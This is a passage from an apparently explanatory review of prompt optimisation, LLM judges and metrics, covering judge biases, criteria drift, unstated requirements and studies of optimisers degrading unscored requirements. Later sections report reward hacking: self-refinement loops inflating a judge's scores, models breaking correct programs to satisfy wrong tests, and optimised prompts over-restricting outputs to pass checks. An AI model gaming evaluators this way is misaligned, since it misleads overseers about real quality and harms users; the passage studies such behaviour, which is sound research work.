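- The criteria model adds standards written in words, such as whether a story's rhythm holds up when read aloud, and a language model grades each text against them.
- The full model also reads the text itself and learns directly from the choices, so nobody has to explain why one text won.

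AUC is the chance that a model ranks a text people chose above one they didn't, and guessing gives 0.5. For upvotes on short stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, the criteria model reached an AUC of 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria therefore captured 57% of the full model's improvement over guessing (0.165 of 0.292). That percentage also depends on the full model's AUC, which fell towards 0.73 when the researchers controlled for features unrelated to quality, such as the time of posting. If the criteria model stayed at 0.665, the criteria would then capture 72%.

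Results for peer review were similar. Criteria captured 64% of what the full model could predict about which papers won prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. They came much closer to the full model in predicting which public comments on a proposed rule a US agency would respond to, trailing it by only 0.02 to 0.03 AUC, compared with about 0.125 for the stories. For law, journalism, mathematics and software overall, criteria captured at least 85%, although the figure was closer to three-quarters for some individual tasks in mathematics and software. They also captured about 85% for upvotes on jokes, which surprised the researchers.

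Adding criteria helps only up to a point. On the stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that further searching would raise it to at most 0.668. They estimate that perfecting the wording of every criterion would add at most 0.05. Two annotators read texts that the full model rated highly but the criteria model didn't, and found that many were clearly written, were experimental or ended with a twist. People can easily name these qualities, but it is hard to describe them well enough for a judge to recognise them.

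Correctness can also be a poor guide to what people prefer, even in mathematics. On the question site Math.SE, automatic correctness checks had an AUC of at most 0.55 for predicting which answers the askers accepted, compared with about 0.65 for written criteria such as whether the argument was brief and clear. Perhaps most of the competing answers were correct, so the checks couldn't separate them.

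These gaps affect which text gets picked. Spangher and colleagues took groups of texts in which people had chosen some and passed over others, and had each model pick one text from each group. In 13 of 16 tasks, the full model picked a human-chosen text more often than the criteria model did. The difference was 6 percentage points for stories, 11 for paper acceptance and 17 for citations. When an optimiser's judge works from a rubric, part of what readers value therefore adds nothing to the score, however carefully someone writes the rubric. The rubric still captures more than half of what the full model can predict in most of these tasks, so raising a low rubric score could well please readers.

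Spangher and colleagues also explored what optimising for criteria might do. They had language models write candidate stories and answers, then compared how the criteria model and the full model ranked them. The criteria model's top-ranked text was on average at the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking, while the full model's top-ranked text was at the 70th percentile of the criteria model's. The researchers present this as an analogue of Goodhart's law, but no person rated these texts. The full model's inputs also include the criteria scores, so one would expect some asymmetry anyway. The results on human choices are much stronger evidence, although upvotes and citations also reflect fashion and which texts people happened to see.

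### How LLM judges compare with readers

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests LLM judges on pairs of stories, also from r/WritingPrompts, in which one story has clearly more upvotes. The researchers kept only pairs where the winner was posted later, and so had less time to collect votes. They also balanced the set so that winners were no longer than losers on the whole. That left 2,480 pairs. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with readers on 73% of them. Small open models agreed on 56% to 60%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%.

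Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old, and newer judges may do better. Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy, because forum votes are a noisy record of what readers think. Training a judge to write out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72%, although such reasoning usually helps in mathematics and coding. Fein and colleagues also tried automatic methods such as TextGrad on the judge's own prompt, but the resulting prompts did worse than those they had written by hand.

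They also tested one of the trained reward models on new material. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt, and 46 readers compared them. The readers' preferences generally matched the reward model's. This supports using such a model to select outputs, but the best and worst of 64 stories should be fairly easy to tell apart, whereas an optimiser late in its run has to choose between prompts that are nearly equal in quality.

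Random errors, even on a quarter of pairs, only blur the comparison between two prompts. Errors that favour one kind of output are far more dangerous, and researchers have found several:

- Position: judges tend to favour a reply because of where it appears in the pair. Fein and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which is the usual remedy.
- Length: before they balanced their data, the winning story was the longer one in 65% of pairs. A reward model trained on the unbalanced data strongly preferred the longer story in most cases, and its accuracy on the balanced test levelled off at 70%.
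- Family: Spangher and colleagues built their full model on Llama and found that it rated Llama's own answers to mathematics questions higher, so they removed those answers. In Epoch's November test, according to Hong, models preferred their own output to better human work.
- Style: Fein and colleagues cite earlier research in which style accounted for judges' verdicts more often than substance did.

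The clearest measurement of length bias comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers asked people to improve summaries of Reddit posts with small edits, then checked how often a reward model and human judges preferred the edited version. When the edit made the summary longer, the reward model preferred it 89.2% of the time, compared with 88.6% for human judges. When the edit made it shorter, the figures were only 66.0% for the reward model and 76.2% for human judges.

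Suppose an optimiser uses a judge with the reward model's error rates. The judge picks the longer reply in 89.2% of cases where users prefer it and in 34.0% of cases where they prefer the shorter one. A new prompt makes every reply longer, and users prefer the longer reply in 45% of cases. The judge will pick the longer reply in 0.45 × 0.892 + 0.55 × 0.340 = 0.588 of cases, so the optimiser records a win for a prompt that users like less. This judge agrees with users on 76% of pairs. A judge that agreed on only 73%, but whose errors were unrelated to length, would put the new prompt's win rate at 48% and correctly reject it. Choosing a judge by its overall agreement with people, the figure developers usually report and try to raise when they tune a judge to human labels, would therefore select the wrong one here.

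### Agreement before and after optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how optimising for ROUGE, a word-overlap score, affects its agreement with people. For each post, they sampled up to 2,048 summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. They did the same with reward models trained on human comparisons. The work predates chat assistants, but human labellers judged the quality of the summaries, whereas Gao and colleagues used a reward model to measure quality in their later overoptimisation curves.

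As the number of samples grew, the quality of the summaries with the highest ROUGE scores peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than that of the summaries the reward models scored highest. But in a separate experiment, reinforcement learning against an early version of the reward model first improved the summaries and then made them worse, until labellers tended to prefer the summaries it scored lower.

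ROUGE looked like a weak but usable metric on pairs of summaries from the baseline models. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons. But on pairs from the better model that the researchers had trained on human feedback, ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models' agreement was 62%.

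Nobody had optimised that better model for ROUGE, so its outputs had not been tuned to exploit a flaw in the metric. More likely, the summaries had improved, and their remaining differences had little to do with word overlap. The same could happen to a support assistant. Early on, some replies answer the wrong question, and even a crude comparison with a reference reply will catch them. Once every reply addresses the question, customers care whether the advice is right and the tone is kind, and word overlap barely measures either.

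ROUGE might keep tracking human preferences for longer under prompt optimisation than it did in the sampling experiment. Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring summary for each post separately, so it can favour wording that matches the reference by chance. A prompt optimiser has to find one instruction that raises the score across all posts, which gives it fewer chance matches to exploit. Stiennon and colleagues didn't test this argument, which rests on how the two methods work. A practical precaution with either method is to measure ROUGE's agreement with human preferences again on the optimised outputs, which for a prompt optimiser come from the winning prompt.

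### Preferences that change or go unstated

People's standards stay fixed in these comparisons while the outputs change, but Shankar (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that the standards can change too. The study introduced EvalGen, a tool that suggests grading criteria and writes code or judge prompts to apply them. The user grades some outputs, and EvalGen keeps the code or prompts that best match those grades. Users needed criteria before they could grade, but grading helped them work out what the criteria should be. Shankar calls this criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them down beforehand.

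Criteria drift means that the labels an optimiser learns from may be out of date. Suppose a support manager grades 100 replies and decides around the fortieth that a reply about a leak should always mention the stopcock. An optimiser that learns from all 100 grades will aim partly at the standard the manager has abandoned. Optimisation can also cause further drift, because a tuned prompt produces replies unlike any the manager has seen, and the manager may have new objections to them.

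Developers also have requirements that they never write down. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, give the example of a trip adviser whose prompt covers tone and clarifying questions but doesn't mention visas or the weather. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising on trips and writing product descriptions. Each test prompt stated only 10 of the 20, but they checked the outputs against all 20, using short programs and LLM judges. On a sample, the judges agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

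Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6% on average, but the models often met it anyway. In 41.1% of cases, outputs met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as a warning about the weather. More capable models met more of the unstated requirements. A metric or prompt that leaves out a requirement therefore doesn't always hurt users, because the task model may meet the requirement by default.

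A model's default behaviour is fragile, though. When OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August one, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim if the prompt didn't ask for this. Across all the model updates that Yang and colleagues examined, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. How well outputs met an unstated requirement also varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as it did for a stated one, even though the prompts differed only in which requirements they included. A prompt optimiser, which repeatedly adds and removes instructions, can therefore change whether the model meets requirements that the prompt doesn't mention.

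Stating every requirement in the prompt isn't a good remedy either. As prompts grew to include most of the 20 requirements, models met up to 19% fewer of those they had been given. Standard prompt optimisers helped little, because an overall score doesn't show which requirement an output missed. Yang and colleagues' optimisers, which receive that information, beat the baselines by 4.8% on average. All these figures describe requirements that a language model extracted or suggested, and a requirement stayed on the list if at least one of three annotators voted for it. A developer might reasonably want these things, but users have not necessarily asked for them.

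Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Should I stop writing prompts manually in favor of automated tools?*, advise developers not to automate too early. They argue that writing a prompt by hand makes people spell out their assumptions and discover what they require. An optimiser can reduce failures that the metric already detects, but it can't find new kinds of failure. They recommend first reading the outputs and taking open-ended notes, which a language model could use to revise the prompt, and optimising only once the team has a good set of tests.

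This advice comes from practitioners who don't compare teams that automated early with teams that waited. It also relies on criteria drift, which is Shankar's own finding, so the two sources aren't independent. Automating early could even help developers discover requirements. For example, a developer who read the rule about safety standards in the tuned ProCare prompt would learn something about how the data had been labelled. But they would have to read the prompt and ask whether the rule makes sense, and Husain and Shankar fear people will skip that work.

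### When a score is likely to mislead

A fixed score is most trustworthy on a well-defined task whose standards people can put into words, such as deciding which public comments need an answer, and when someone has recently checked it against people on similar outputs. It is more likely to mislead under the following conditions, which run roughly from the best supported to the least:

1. The outputs have changed since anyone checked the metric. Stiennon and colleagues observed this directly, with people as the standard.
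2. Success depends on the votes of a large crowd. Across 28 of Spangher and colleagues' tasks, the share of preference that criteria missed tended to grow with the number of people judging, with a correlation of 0.46. For editors' best-of lists of stories, the criteria missed nothing that the full model could predict.
3. The judge overrates something that a prompt can easily change. Researchers have measured this bias best for length, which one added sentence can alter.
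4. The candidates are close in quality. On Math.SE, criteria came nearer to the full model in predicting accepted answers than in predicting votes, yet relying on them to pick a winner cost more for accepted answers (6.8 points against 1.4). Spangher and colleagues attribute this to closer contests. Epoch's two leading models, level on the index and 17 points apart under hand grading, are a single case of the same kind.
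5. Users depend on behaviour that the prompt doesn't ask for, especially in situations that come up only occasionally. Yang and colleagues measured this on models from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger models may guess better.
6. Someone settled the criteria before reading many outputs. Shankar observed the drift among users of one tool, and how often it changes which prompt wins is unknown.
7. The quality people want gets worse as general ability improves. The safety ratings in Schaeffer and colleagues' study fit this pattern, but only across four models of one family.

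## Experiments on requirements the score leaves out

Han and Kim built their test case to find out whether prompt optimisers damage unscored requirements in practice. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs.

### Design of the study

Han and Kim ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on three public benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that can't be answered from the text. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that code can check. On HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0, the target metric was exact match on answerable questions. It did not score the starting prompt's rules on format (a bare JSON object), abstention, length or, on HotpotQA, citations.

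The task model was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the proposer model was Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each run allowed 500 calls to the task model, enough to try between 1 and 10 distinct prompts. Responses on HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0 could be no longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), both during optimisation and in the final test. Of the 54 runs, 27 used the target metric alone, with each optimiser running three times on each benchmark, and the other 27 added a penalty for breaking requirements.

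Code checked every output. A citation passed if it matched the title of any supplied paragraph, even one that had nothing to do with the answer. The code graded the first JSON object in each response and ignored any text around it. A response with no JSON object scored zero for exact match and counted as violating every requirement about the answer's content.

The main measure was net regression, which is new violations minus repairs, divided by the number of test items. Suppose a starting prompt and an optimised prompt are each tested on 450 questions. On 120 of them only the starting prompt produces proper citations, and on 20 only the optimised prompt does. Net regression is then (120 − 20)/450, or 22.2 percentage points. A negative figure means an improvement, and a figure near zero can result from many changes that cancel out. When Han and Kim ran the starting prompt twice, at most 0.7%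 of items showed a new violation of any requirement, so run-to-run noise was small.

### The preregistered result

On HotpotQA, exact match rose from 0.193 to 0.406 with MIPROv2, 0.517 with TextGrad and 0.536 with GEPA. Citations appeared to get much worse, with net regressions of 41.6, 10.7 and 22.3 points respectively. Abstention and answer length deteriorated too. The four hypotheses fared as follows:

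| Hypothesis | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Each optimiser makes at least one unscored requirement worse | Held for all three, with large effects only on HotpotQA |
| New violations exceed run-to-run noise | Held in 36 of 36 comparisons on HotpotQA, 4 of 27 on SQuAD 2.0 and 6 of 81 on IFEval |
| A simple gate halves new violations and costs at most one point on the target metric | Failed |
| Violations concentrate where the optimiser has deleted a requirement's key phrase (exploratory) | Failed, because the phrase survived in 61 of 63 cases |

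The other two benchmarks showed little sign of damage. On SQuAD 2.0, exact match rose from 0.350 to at least 0.720, while abstention improved by 2.0 to 5.7 points and answer length hardly changed. On IFEval, the starting prompt already scored 0.908, and optimisation changed the score by less than a point. A few groups of IFEval instructions met the formal criterion for regression because a single item changed in all three runs, but Han and Kim don't treat this as evidence.

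Compliance with the format rule improved on both question-answering benchmarks, but only because it started so low. With the starting prompt, 90.4% of HotpotQA outputs and 99.5% of SQuAD 2.0 outputs broke the rule. The HotpotQA outputs usually broke it by including a code fence, a pair of markers that display text as code, which software can easily strip.

### Responses that ran out of room

Citation, abstention and length violations rose and fell together across the HotpotQA runs, which suggested a common cause. Han and Kim found that 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations came from responses with no JSON object. The optimised prompts led the model to write out its reasoning first, and it reached the 200-token limit before answering. Across all conditions, all 1,629 responses without a JSON object were exactly 200 tokens long. Each of these failures counted as a violation of several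 requirements.

Where both prompts produced a JSON object, net regression was within 3 points of zero on every content requirement. That comparison could flatter the optimised prompts, since the questions that need the longest reasoning drop out of it. Han and Kim therefore tested the same HotpotQA prompts again with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and all 4,500 responses finished normally:

| HotpotQA measure | Token limit | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
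|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 | 0.193 | 0.536 | 0.406 | 0.517 |
| Exact match | 1,024 | 0.193 | 0.622 | 0.639 | 0.549 |
| Responses with no JSON object | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Responses with no JSON object | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net regression in citations (points) | 200 | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| Net regression in citations (points) | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
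| Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | 200 | 89.3% | 32.7% | 22.2% | 58.0% |
| Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | 1,024 | 89.3% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 87.8% |

With the higher limit, citations were slightly better than under the starting prompt, and no content requirement got worse by more than half a point. MIPROv2 went from the least accurate optimiser to the most accurate. Han and Kim planned these analyses only after seeing the first results and ran no significance tests on them, but the failure disappeared completely when the limit went up, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

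Responses still included reasoning before the answer. At 1,024 tokens, it appeared in 38.9% of responses with GEPA's prompts, 62.2% with MIPROv2's and 25.7% with TextGrad's, compared with 2.7% under the starting prompt. This reasoning breaks the instruction to output only JSON. It probably explains much of the gain in accuracy, since HotpotQA questions take several steps to answer, though Han and Kim didn't test the effect of reasoning separately.

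Results from models that reason by default before giving a visible answer fit this explanation. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on two such models, and on HotpotQA it didn't improve on a one-line prompt with either. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether the explanation is correct.

Giummarra and colleagues also separate three things that can change a score: better reasoning, a final answer the grader can read, and requests that finish. GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 0.852 to 0.908, which they attribute mainly to more readable answers. Problems with extracting answers can therefore exaggerate both gains in ability and losses of compliance.

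### What survives of the broad claim

Given enough room, the optimised prompts were more accurate and met the content requirements about as well as before, so this study doesn't support the broad claim that optimising one score erodes everything else the prompt asks for. However, the optimisers settled on prompts whose responses broke an explicit rule about output format. This didn't affect the target metric because the grader allowed extra text. Software that accepts only bare JSON would fail on every such response, while more tolerant software would recover the answer.

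Under the 200-token limit, however, the harm was real. Exact match hid it because wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, and because the optimisers' training and validation items included no unanswerable questions. The HotpotQA test set had 300 answerable questions and 150 unanswerable ones. If a correct abstention counts the same as a correct answer, the published rates imply that the starting prompt handled about 192 of the 450 correctly. GEPA's prompts handled 210 and TextGrad's 242. MIPROv2's handled only 155, fewer than the starting prompt, even though MIPROv2 had more than doubled its target score.

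That verdict depends on how many of users' questions are unanswerable. By the same arithmetic, MIPROv2's prompts would come out ahead if fewer than about 24% were. The score was not a sound guide because the validation items didn't reflect the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions that users ask.

Reading the optimised prompts might not have revealed the problem, because the key phrase of each requirement was nearly always still there. Net regression occurred in 27 of the 61 cases where the phrase remained. The check searched only for the phrase, so it could miss weaker or contradictory wording nearby. Han and Kim recommend reporting the share of truncated and unreadable responses alongside the target metric, which would have exposed the failure immediately.

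The study used a single task model and short searches, and Han and Kim warn that it could have missed small effects. It also checked whether responses met stated requirements, but did not ask users which responses they preferred. Some readers might welcome visible reasoning because it helps them check an answer, while others would find it a nuisance. An answer could also pass every check but cite an irrelevant paragraph, and a user who followed the citation would be unhappy with it.

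### Gates that reject prompts for breaking requirements

Han and Kim also tested two gates, which are rules that penalise or reject a prompt for breaking a requirement, however accurate the prompt is. After optimisation, the selection gate tested the best three candidates from each run on the validation items and 50 unanswerable questions. It accepted only those with no net regression on any requirement. If none passed, it kept the starting prompt.

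On HotpotQA the selection gate rejected all 21 candidates, and exact match fell back to 0.187. The rejections followed from the rule, because the candidates did lose answers at 200 tokens. But the rule was too strict to be useful, since it rejected TextGrad's prompts even though they produced more correct responses overall than the starting prompt. On SQuAD 2.0 the gate kept an optimised prompt in five of nine runs, and average exact match was 0.497 to 0.612, compared with 0.720 to 0.780 without the gate.

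Noise made the rule even stricter. In three HotpotQA runs, the starting prompt itself failed by one or two items when retested. If a harmless prompt had a one-in-five chance of looking slightly worse on each requirement, it would pass four independent checks only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and each further requirement would lower its chances.

During optimisation, the in-loop gate gave a score of zero to any output that broke a requirement and sent the proposer model a description of the violation. On HotpotQA this raised the share of outputs in strictly valid JSON from 19.2% to 73.7% with GEPA and from 63.6% to 78.4% with TextGrad. Exact match fell by 6 points with GEPA and 14 points with TextGrad. Most of the reductions in new violations were smaller than the 50% threshold Han and Kim had set.

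The in-loop gate stopped MIPROv2 from making progress, and all six question-answering runs returned the starting prompt. That prompt scored at most 0.055 under the gate, mostly because of its code fences, so it should have been easy to beat. Han and Kim didn't find out why no other candidate replaced it.

Truncation accounted for only part of the lost accuracy. At 1,024 tokens, GEPA's prompts scored 0.549 with the gate and 0.622 without it, and TextGrad's scored 0.428 and 0.549. For many applications, stripping out the reasoning with software would be better than losing that much accuracy.

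A gate worked better at DoorDash, where the starting prompt already met the mandatory rules. Vashisht, Hu and Yang (2026), in *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents*, used GEPA to shorten the 36,336-token prompt of an assistant for merchants. A candidate scored zero if it broke a mandatory rule, or if its average on any of ten skills fell more than 0.02 below the starting prompt's. The remaining candidates were ranked by correctness, and length only broke ties. The winning prompts, for models from three companies, were 3.5% to 7.6% shorter than the starting prompt. None showed a loss of correctness on 196 held-out tasks, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctness rose by 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1.

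The gate's job was easier at DoorDash because the optimiser was tidying a finished prompt and didn't need to break a format rule to gain accuracy. A serious fault still nearly got through. One candidate deleted the instructions on which store ID to use, and the check on skill averages rejected it. A later candidate inherited the deletion but passed that check, because the tasks sampled in that round didn't need those instructions. It also passed a second check, which looked for the rule's text and found a duplicate elsewhere. A wider test later showed that the candidate's score on sales questions had dropped from 0.90 to 0.00. Vashisht and colleagues expect the mandatory-rule check to prevent a repeat, since it tests every candidate regardless of which tasks are sampled.

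### Optimising several objectives at once

Multi-objective prompt optimisation scores the extra requirements alongside the main one. *MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) optimises accuracy together with the cost of running the prompt, calculated from the number of input and output tokens. It returns prompts with different trade-offs between cost and accuracy, and the user chooses among them. It beat a method built on a standard evolutionary algorithm in 8 of 12 combinations of model and task. Its most accurate prompts did not differ significantly in accuracy from those of GEPA, which does not optimise for cost, so optimising for cost as well need not reduce accuracy.

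Büssing and colleagues also tested omission directly by removing parts of the cost score. Without the penalty on input tokens, input length more than doubled on grade-school mathematics and more than tripled on a task that separates opinions from facts. Removing the penalty on output tokens had almost no effect on output length in mathematics, but on the other task output grew by about 40%, with wide variation between runs. Input length may have grown more because an optimiser controls the length of its prompt directly and the length of the answers only indirectly.

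Longer prompts aren't necessarily more accurate. In *ESPO*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested their own optimiser against GEPA on seven benchmarks. GEPA's prompts averaged 1,878 characters, while theirs averaged 1,004 and were 3.8 points more accurate on average. Their optimiser has no explicit length penalty, but one of its strategies merges redundant rules, and it chooses the shorter prompt when two are tied. All the optimisers tested started from deliberately bad prompts, so the results may not carry over to a prompt that someone has already refined.

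Another approach is to set a minimum for each extra requirement and find the best prompt that meets it. *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to summarisation, with ROUGE as the main score and a threshold for brevity. The method tests all the candidates briefly, ranks those that seem to meet the threshold above those that don't, drops the lowest and uses the remaining budget to test the rest. With 100 candidates, it recovered more than 80% and 90% of the best qualifying prompt's ROUGE score in the two settings where it helped most. Spreading the tests evenly recovered 20% to 50%.

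In those results, a prompt qualifies if it reaches 90% of the brevity threshold, which makes the rule more forgiving than Han and Kim's selection gate. A person sets the threshold by deciding what is acceptable, so it doesn't depend on how well the starting prompt did, but both scores are still proxies.

In *Pareto Prompt Optimization*, Zhao, Yoon and colleagues (2025) train a small model to write prompts, using comparisons between pairs of prompts instead of a weighted sum of scores. If one prompt is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, training makes the model more likely to write prompts like it. If each prompt is better on a different objective, training keeps their probabilities similar, which preserves a variety of trade-offs.

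Zhao and colleagues tested their method on rewriting negative restaurant reviews as positive ones, with scores for sentiment, preserved content and the fluency of the prompt. They compared methods by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of prompts matches or beats. Their method reached 2,406, compared with 572 for a method that added the scores. The task model was GPT-2 XL, which is old and small. They also expect the method to become less efficient with many objectives, because one prompt will rarely win on all of them.

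Comparing prompts this way doesn't fix a bad metric. Zhao and colleagues trained prompts for classifying film reviews with one measure of fluency and tested them with another. Hypervolume fell from 83.0 to 68.3 with their method and from 76.5 to 54.4 when the scores were added together. Their method lost almost nothing on two of the other three datasets, so the damage from a mismatched metric varied a lot between tasks.

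Requirements can also interfere with each other within a single prompt. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) used TextGrad to tune an LLM judge that rates summaries for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. They measured success by how well the judge's ratings correlated with those of human experts. With Qwen3 models, 6 of 10 set-ups never improved on the starting instruction, "Rate from 1 to 5".

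Part of the problem was that the feedback became generic when one model call had to suggest improvements for all four criteria. Another model's rating of how closely the feedback focused on each criterion fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10. Good instructions also worked badly together. Instructions tuned separately gave an average correlation of 0.305, but a prompt that combined the best one for each criterion gave 0.220, below the untuned prompt's 0.284. Darshan and Divekar suspect that long instructions drew attention away from short ones, since the fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while the relevance instruction had stayed at about 4.

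Every set-up improved with the stronger DeepSeek v4 models. Tuning one criterion at a time gave the largest gain, from 0.287 to 0.403, which Darshan and Divekar take as confirmation that optimising criteria together is harder. But the prompts that covered all four criteria started higher, at about 0.38, and finished between 0.409 and 0.429. A developer choosing by the final result would pick a combined prompt, so the interference may be largely a weakness of the smaller models.

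## Experiments on prompts that game the scoring criteria

An optimiser can also raise its score by meeting the criteria in a way that users never asked for. Suppose a user wants at least 50 sentences and a program counts them. A prompt that specifies exactly 65 will pass more reliably, but it rules out every other length the user would have accepted. Researchers studied this kind of gaming in 2024, in loops where a language model repeatedly revises a single piece of writing, before looking for it in prompts.

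### Essays revised for a judge

Two papers from 2024 showed that a feedback loop can exploit an evaluator without any change to the model's weights. In the study by Alexander Pan and colleagues, a model repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. The engagement goal left out toxicity, and the study relied on simulated people. Jane Pan, He and colleagues, who describe that study in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, wanted to know whether a judge's scores would drift away from real people's when both used the same rubric.

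In their experiment, one model played both author and judge. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave it an overall score and suggested improvements, and the author then rewrote it. The loop ran for five rounds on each of 23 college application essays. The researchers varied whether the author and the judge could see one earlier round or three, which made 92 sequences of essays for GPT-3.5 and 92 for GPT-4. They hired 23 annotators with a background in the humanities and assigned three to each essay, so that no annotator saw two essays from the same sequence.

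GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. Over the rounds, the judge's scores climbed well above the annotators', which fell in the last round. An offline judge, the same model with no access to the earlier rounds, stayed close to the annotators, so the inflation came from the judge's part in the exchange and not simply from using a language model to grade. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar. On the other items, the annotators saw no improvement after the first rewrite, or saw the essay get worse.

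In one published example of this, the judge criticised an essay for lacking vivid sensory description. The author replaced "I felt a shadow enveloping me" with "an overwhelming sense of disappointment lingered within me" and made similar changes elsewhere. The judge then praised the vivid description and raised the score for detail from 5 to 8, though most readers would probably call the new version less vivid. Two rounds later the author returned the essay apparently unchanged, and the judge lowered its score for detail from 9 to 7, so the scores were noisy as well as inflated.

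The gap between the judge's and annotators' scores appeared when the author and judge could see the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, but each setting had only 23 essays, too few to rule out a smaller gap. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads the model to misread the rubric in the same way in both roles. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, though less so, and the annotators' scores rose in the later rounds. Prompt optimisers usually have a judge grade each output in a fresh call, which is closer to the offline judge and probably safer.

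Later models can still make good work worse to satisfy incorrect feedback. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each of 184 competition programming problems, so that a correct program would fail them. Six models then revised their programs for up to eight rounds, seeing one failed test each time. All six ended with fewer correct programs than they started with, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. Claude kept getting worse from round to round, although it kept improving when the tests were accurate. GPT-5 tended to break a program to fit a wrong test and repair it when the next test was right.

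"Reward hacking" is a harsh name for some of this behaviour, since a programmer who trusted the tests might do the same. For most of the models, the most common error was to reinterpret the problem and solve the new version instead. Writing a special case to pass the test was fairly rare. Similarly, a prompt optimiser that learns from mislabelled examples could rewrite a correct instruction to fit a wrong label.

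### PrefPO and IFEval-Hard

Singhal and colleagues looked for gaming in the prompts themselves. Their optimiser, PrefPO, needs only a starting prompt and some criteria in plain language:

1. Start with a pool of prompts. If the user supplies only one, a model writes a variant of it.
2. Draw two prompts at random and run the task model on both.
3. Show the outputs and the criteria to a judge, which picks the better output and explains what the other one lacks. The judge never sees the prompts.
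4. Give the losing prompt and the explanation to the proposer model, which writes a new version for the pool.
5. After 15 rounds, choose the best prompt in the pool.

GPT-4o was the task model, and GPT-5 was both judge and proposer. Hiding the prompts from the judge makes it assess each prompt by its output rather than its wording.

The test for gaming used IFEval-Hard, a set of 148 prompts from IFEval that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. Each item is a complete request, such as one for an essay of fewer than 300 words, and the optimiser rewrites it. GEPA and MIPROv2 look for one prompt to use with many inputs, so the researchers compared PrefPO only with TextGrad. A prompt passed if all 20 of its responses met every requirement that IFEval's code checks. PrefPO's prompts passed on 82.4% of items and TextGrad's on 84.5%, a difference of three items.

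The winner's curse may have inflated these pass rates, because the researchers chose each final prompt by its pass rate over 20 responses and may have published those same rates. A prompt that works 95% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 independent attempts, but among 15 such prompts, at least one will almost certainly pass all 20. This would inflate both optimisers' rates, so it matters less for the comparison between them.

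PrefPO's judge can also work without correct answers, which the researchers tested on nine tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. With the answers, PrefPO averaged 87.5% accuracy, about the same as MIPROv2 (87.3%) and GEPA (87.0%). Without them, it averaged 83.9%, though its accuracy changed little on six of the nine tasks. The runs without answers hid them while PrefPO rewrote the prompts, but the researchers seem to have used labelled validation items to pick the winning prompt.

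Accuracy fell most on a task that asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, from 81.8% with the answers to 67.7% without them. Without the answers, the judge identified the better prompt only 42% to 54% of the time, even with ties counted as correct, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points. On IFEval-Hard, the judge was right 82% of the time without any answers because it could check the criteria itself. Comparisons can therefore replace labels, but only on tasks where the judge can tell a good output from a bad one.

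### From "at least 50" to "exactly 65"

Singhal and colleagues use the term "prompt hacking" for prompts that restrict the output more than the criteria require so that it passes more often. For example, TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". Other prompts lowered a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words that the original request allowed.

One of TextGrad's prompts asks for a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, where the only formal requirement was a fixed closing line. The optimised prompt runs to 4,002 characters and forbids quotation marks, apostrophes, contractions and accented letters, so the poem can't put dialogue in quotation marks or spell "café" with its accent. PrefPO-Minimal, a variant that tells the proposer model to change as little as possible, produced a 302-character prompt for the same poem. Both prompts passed the test every time, so the extra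 rules restricted the poem without improving the result.

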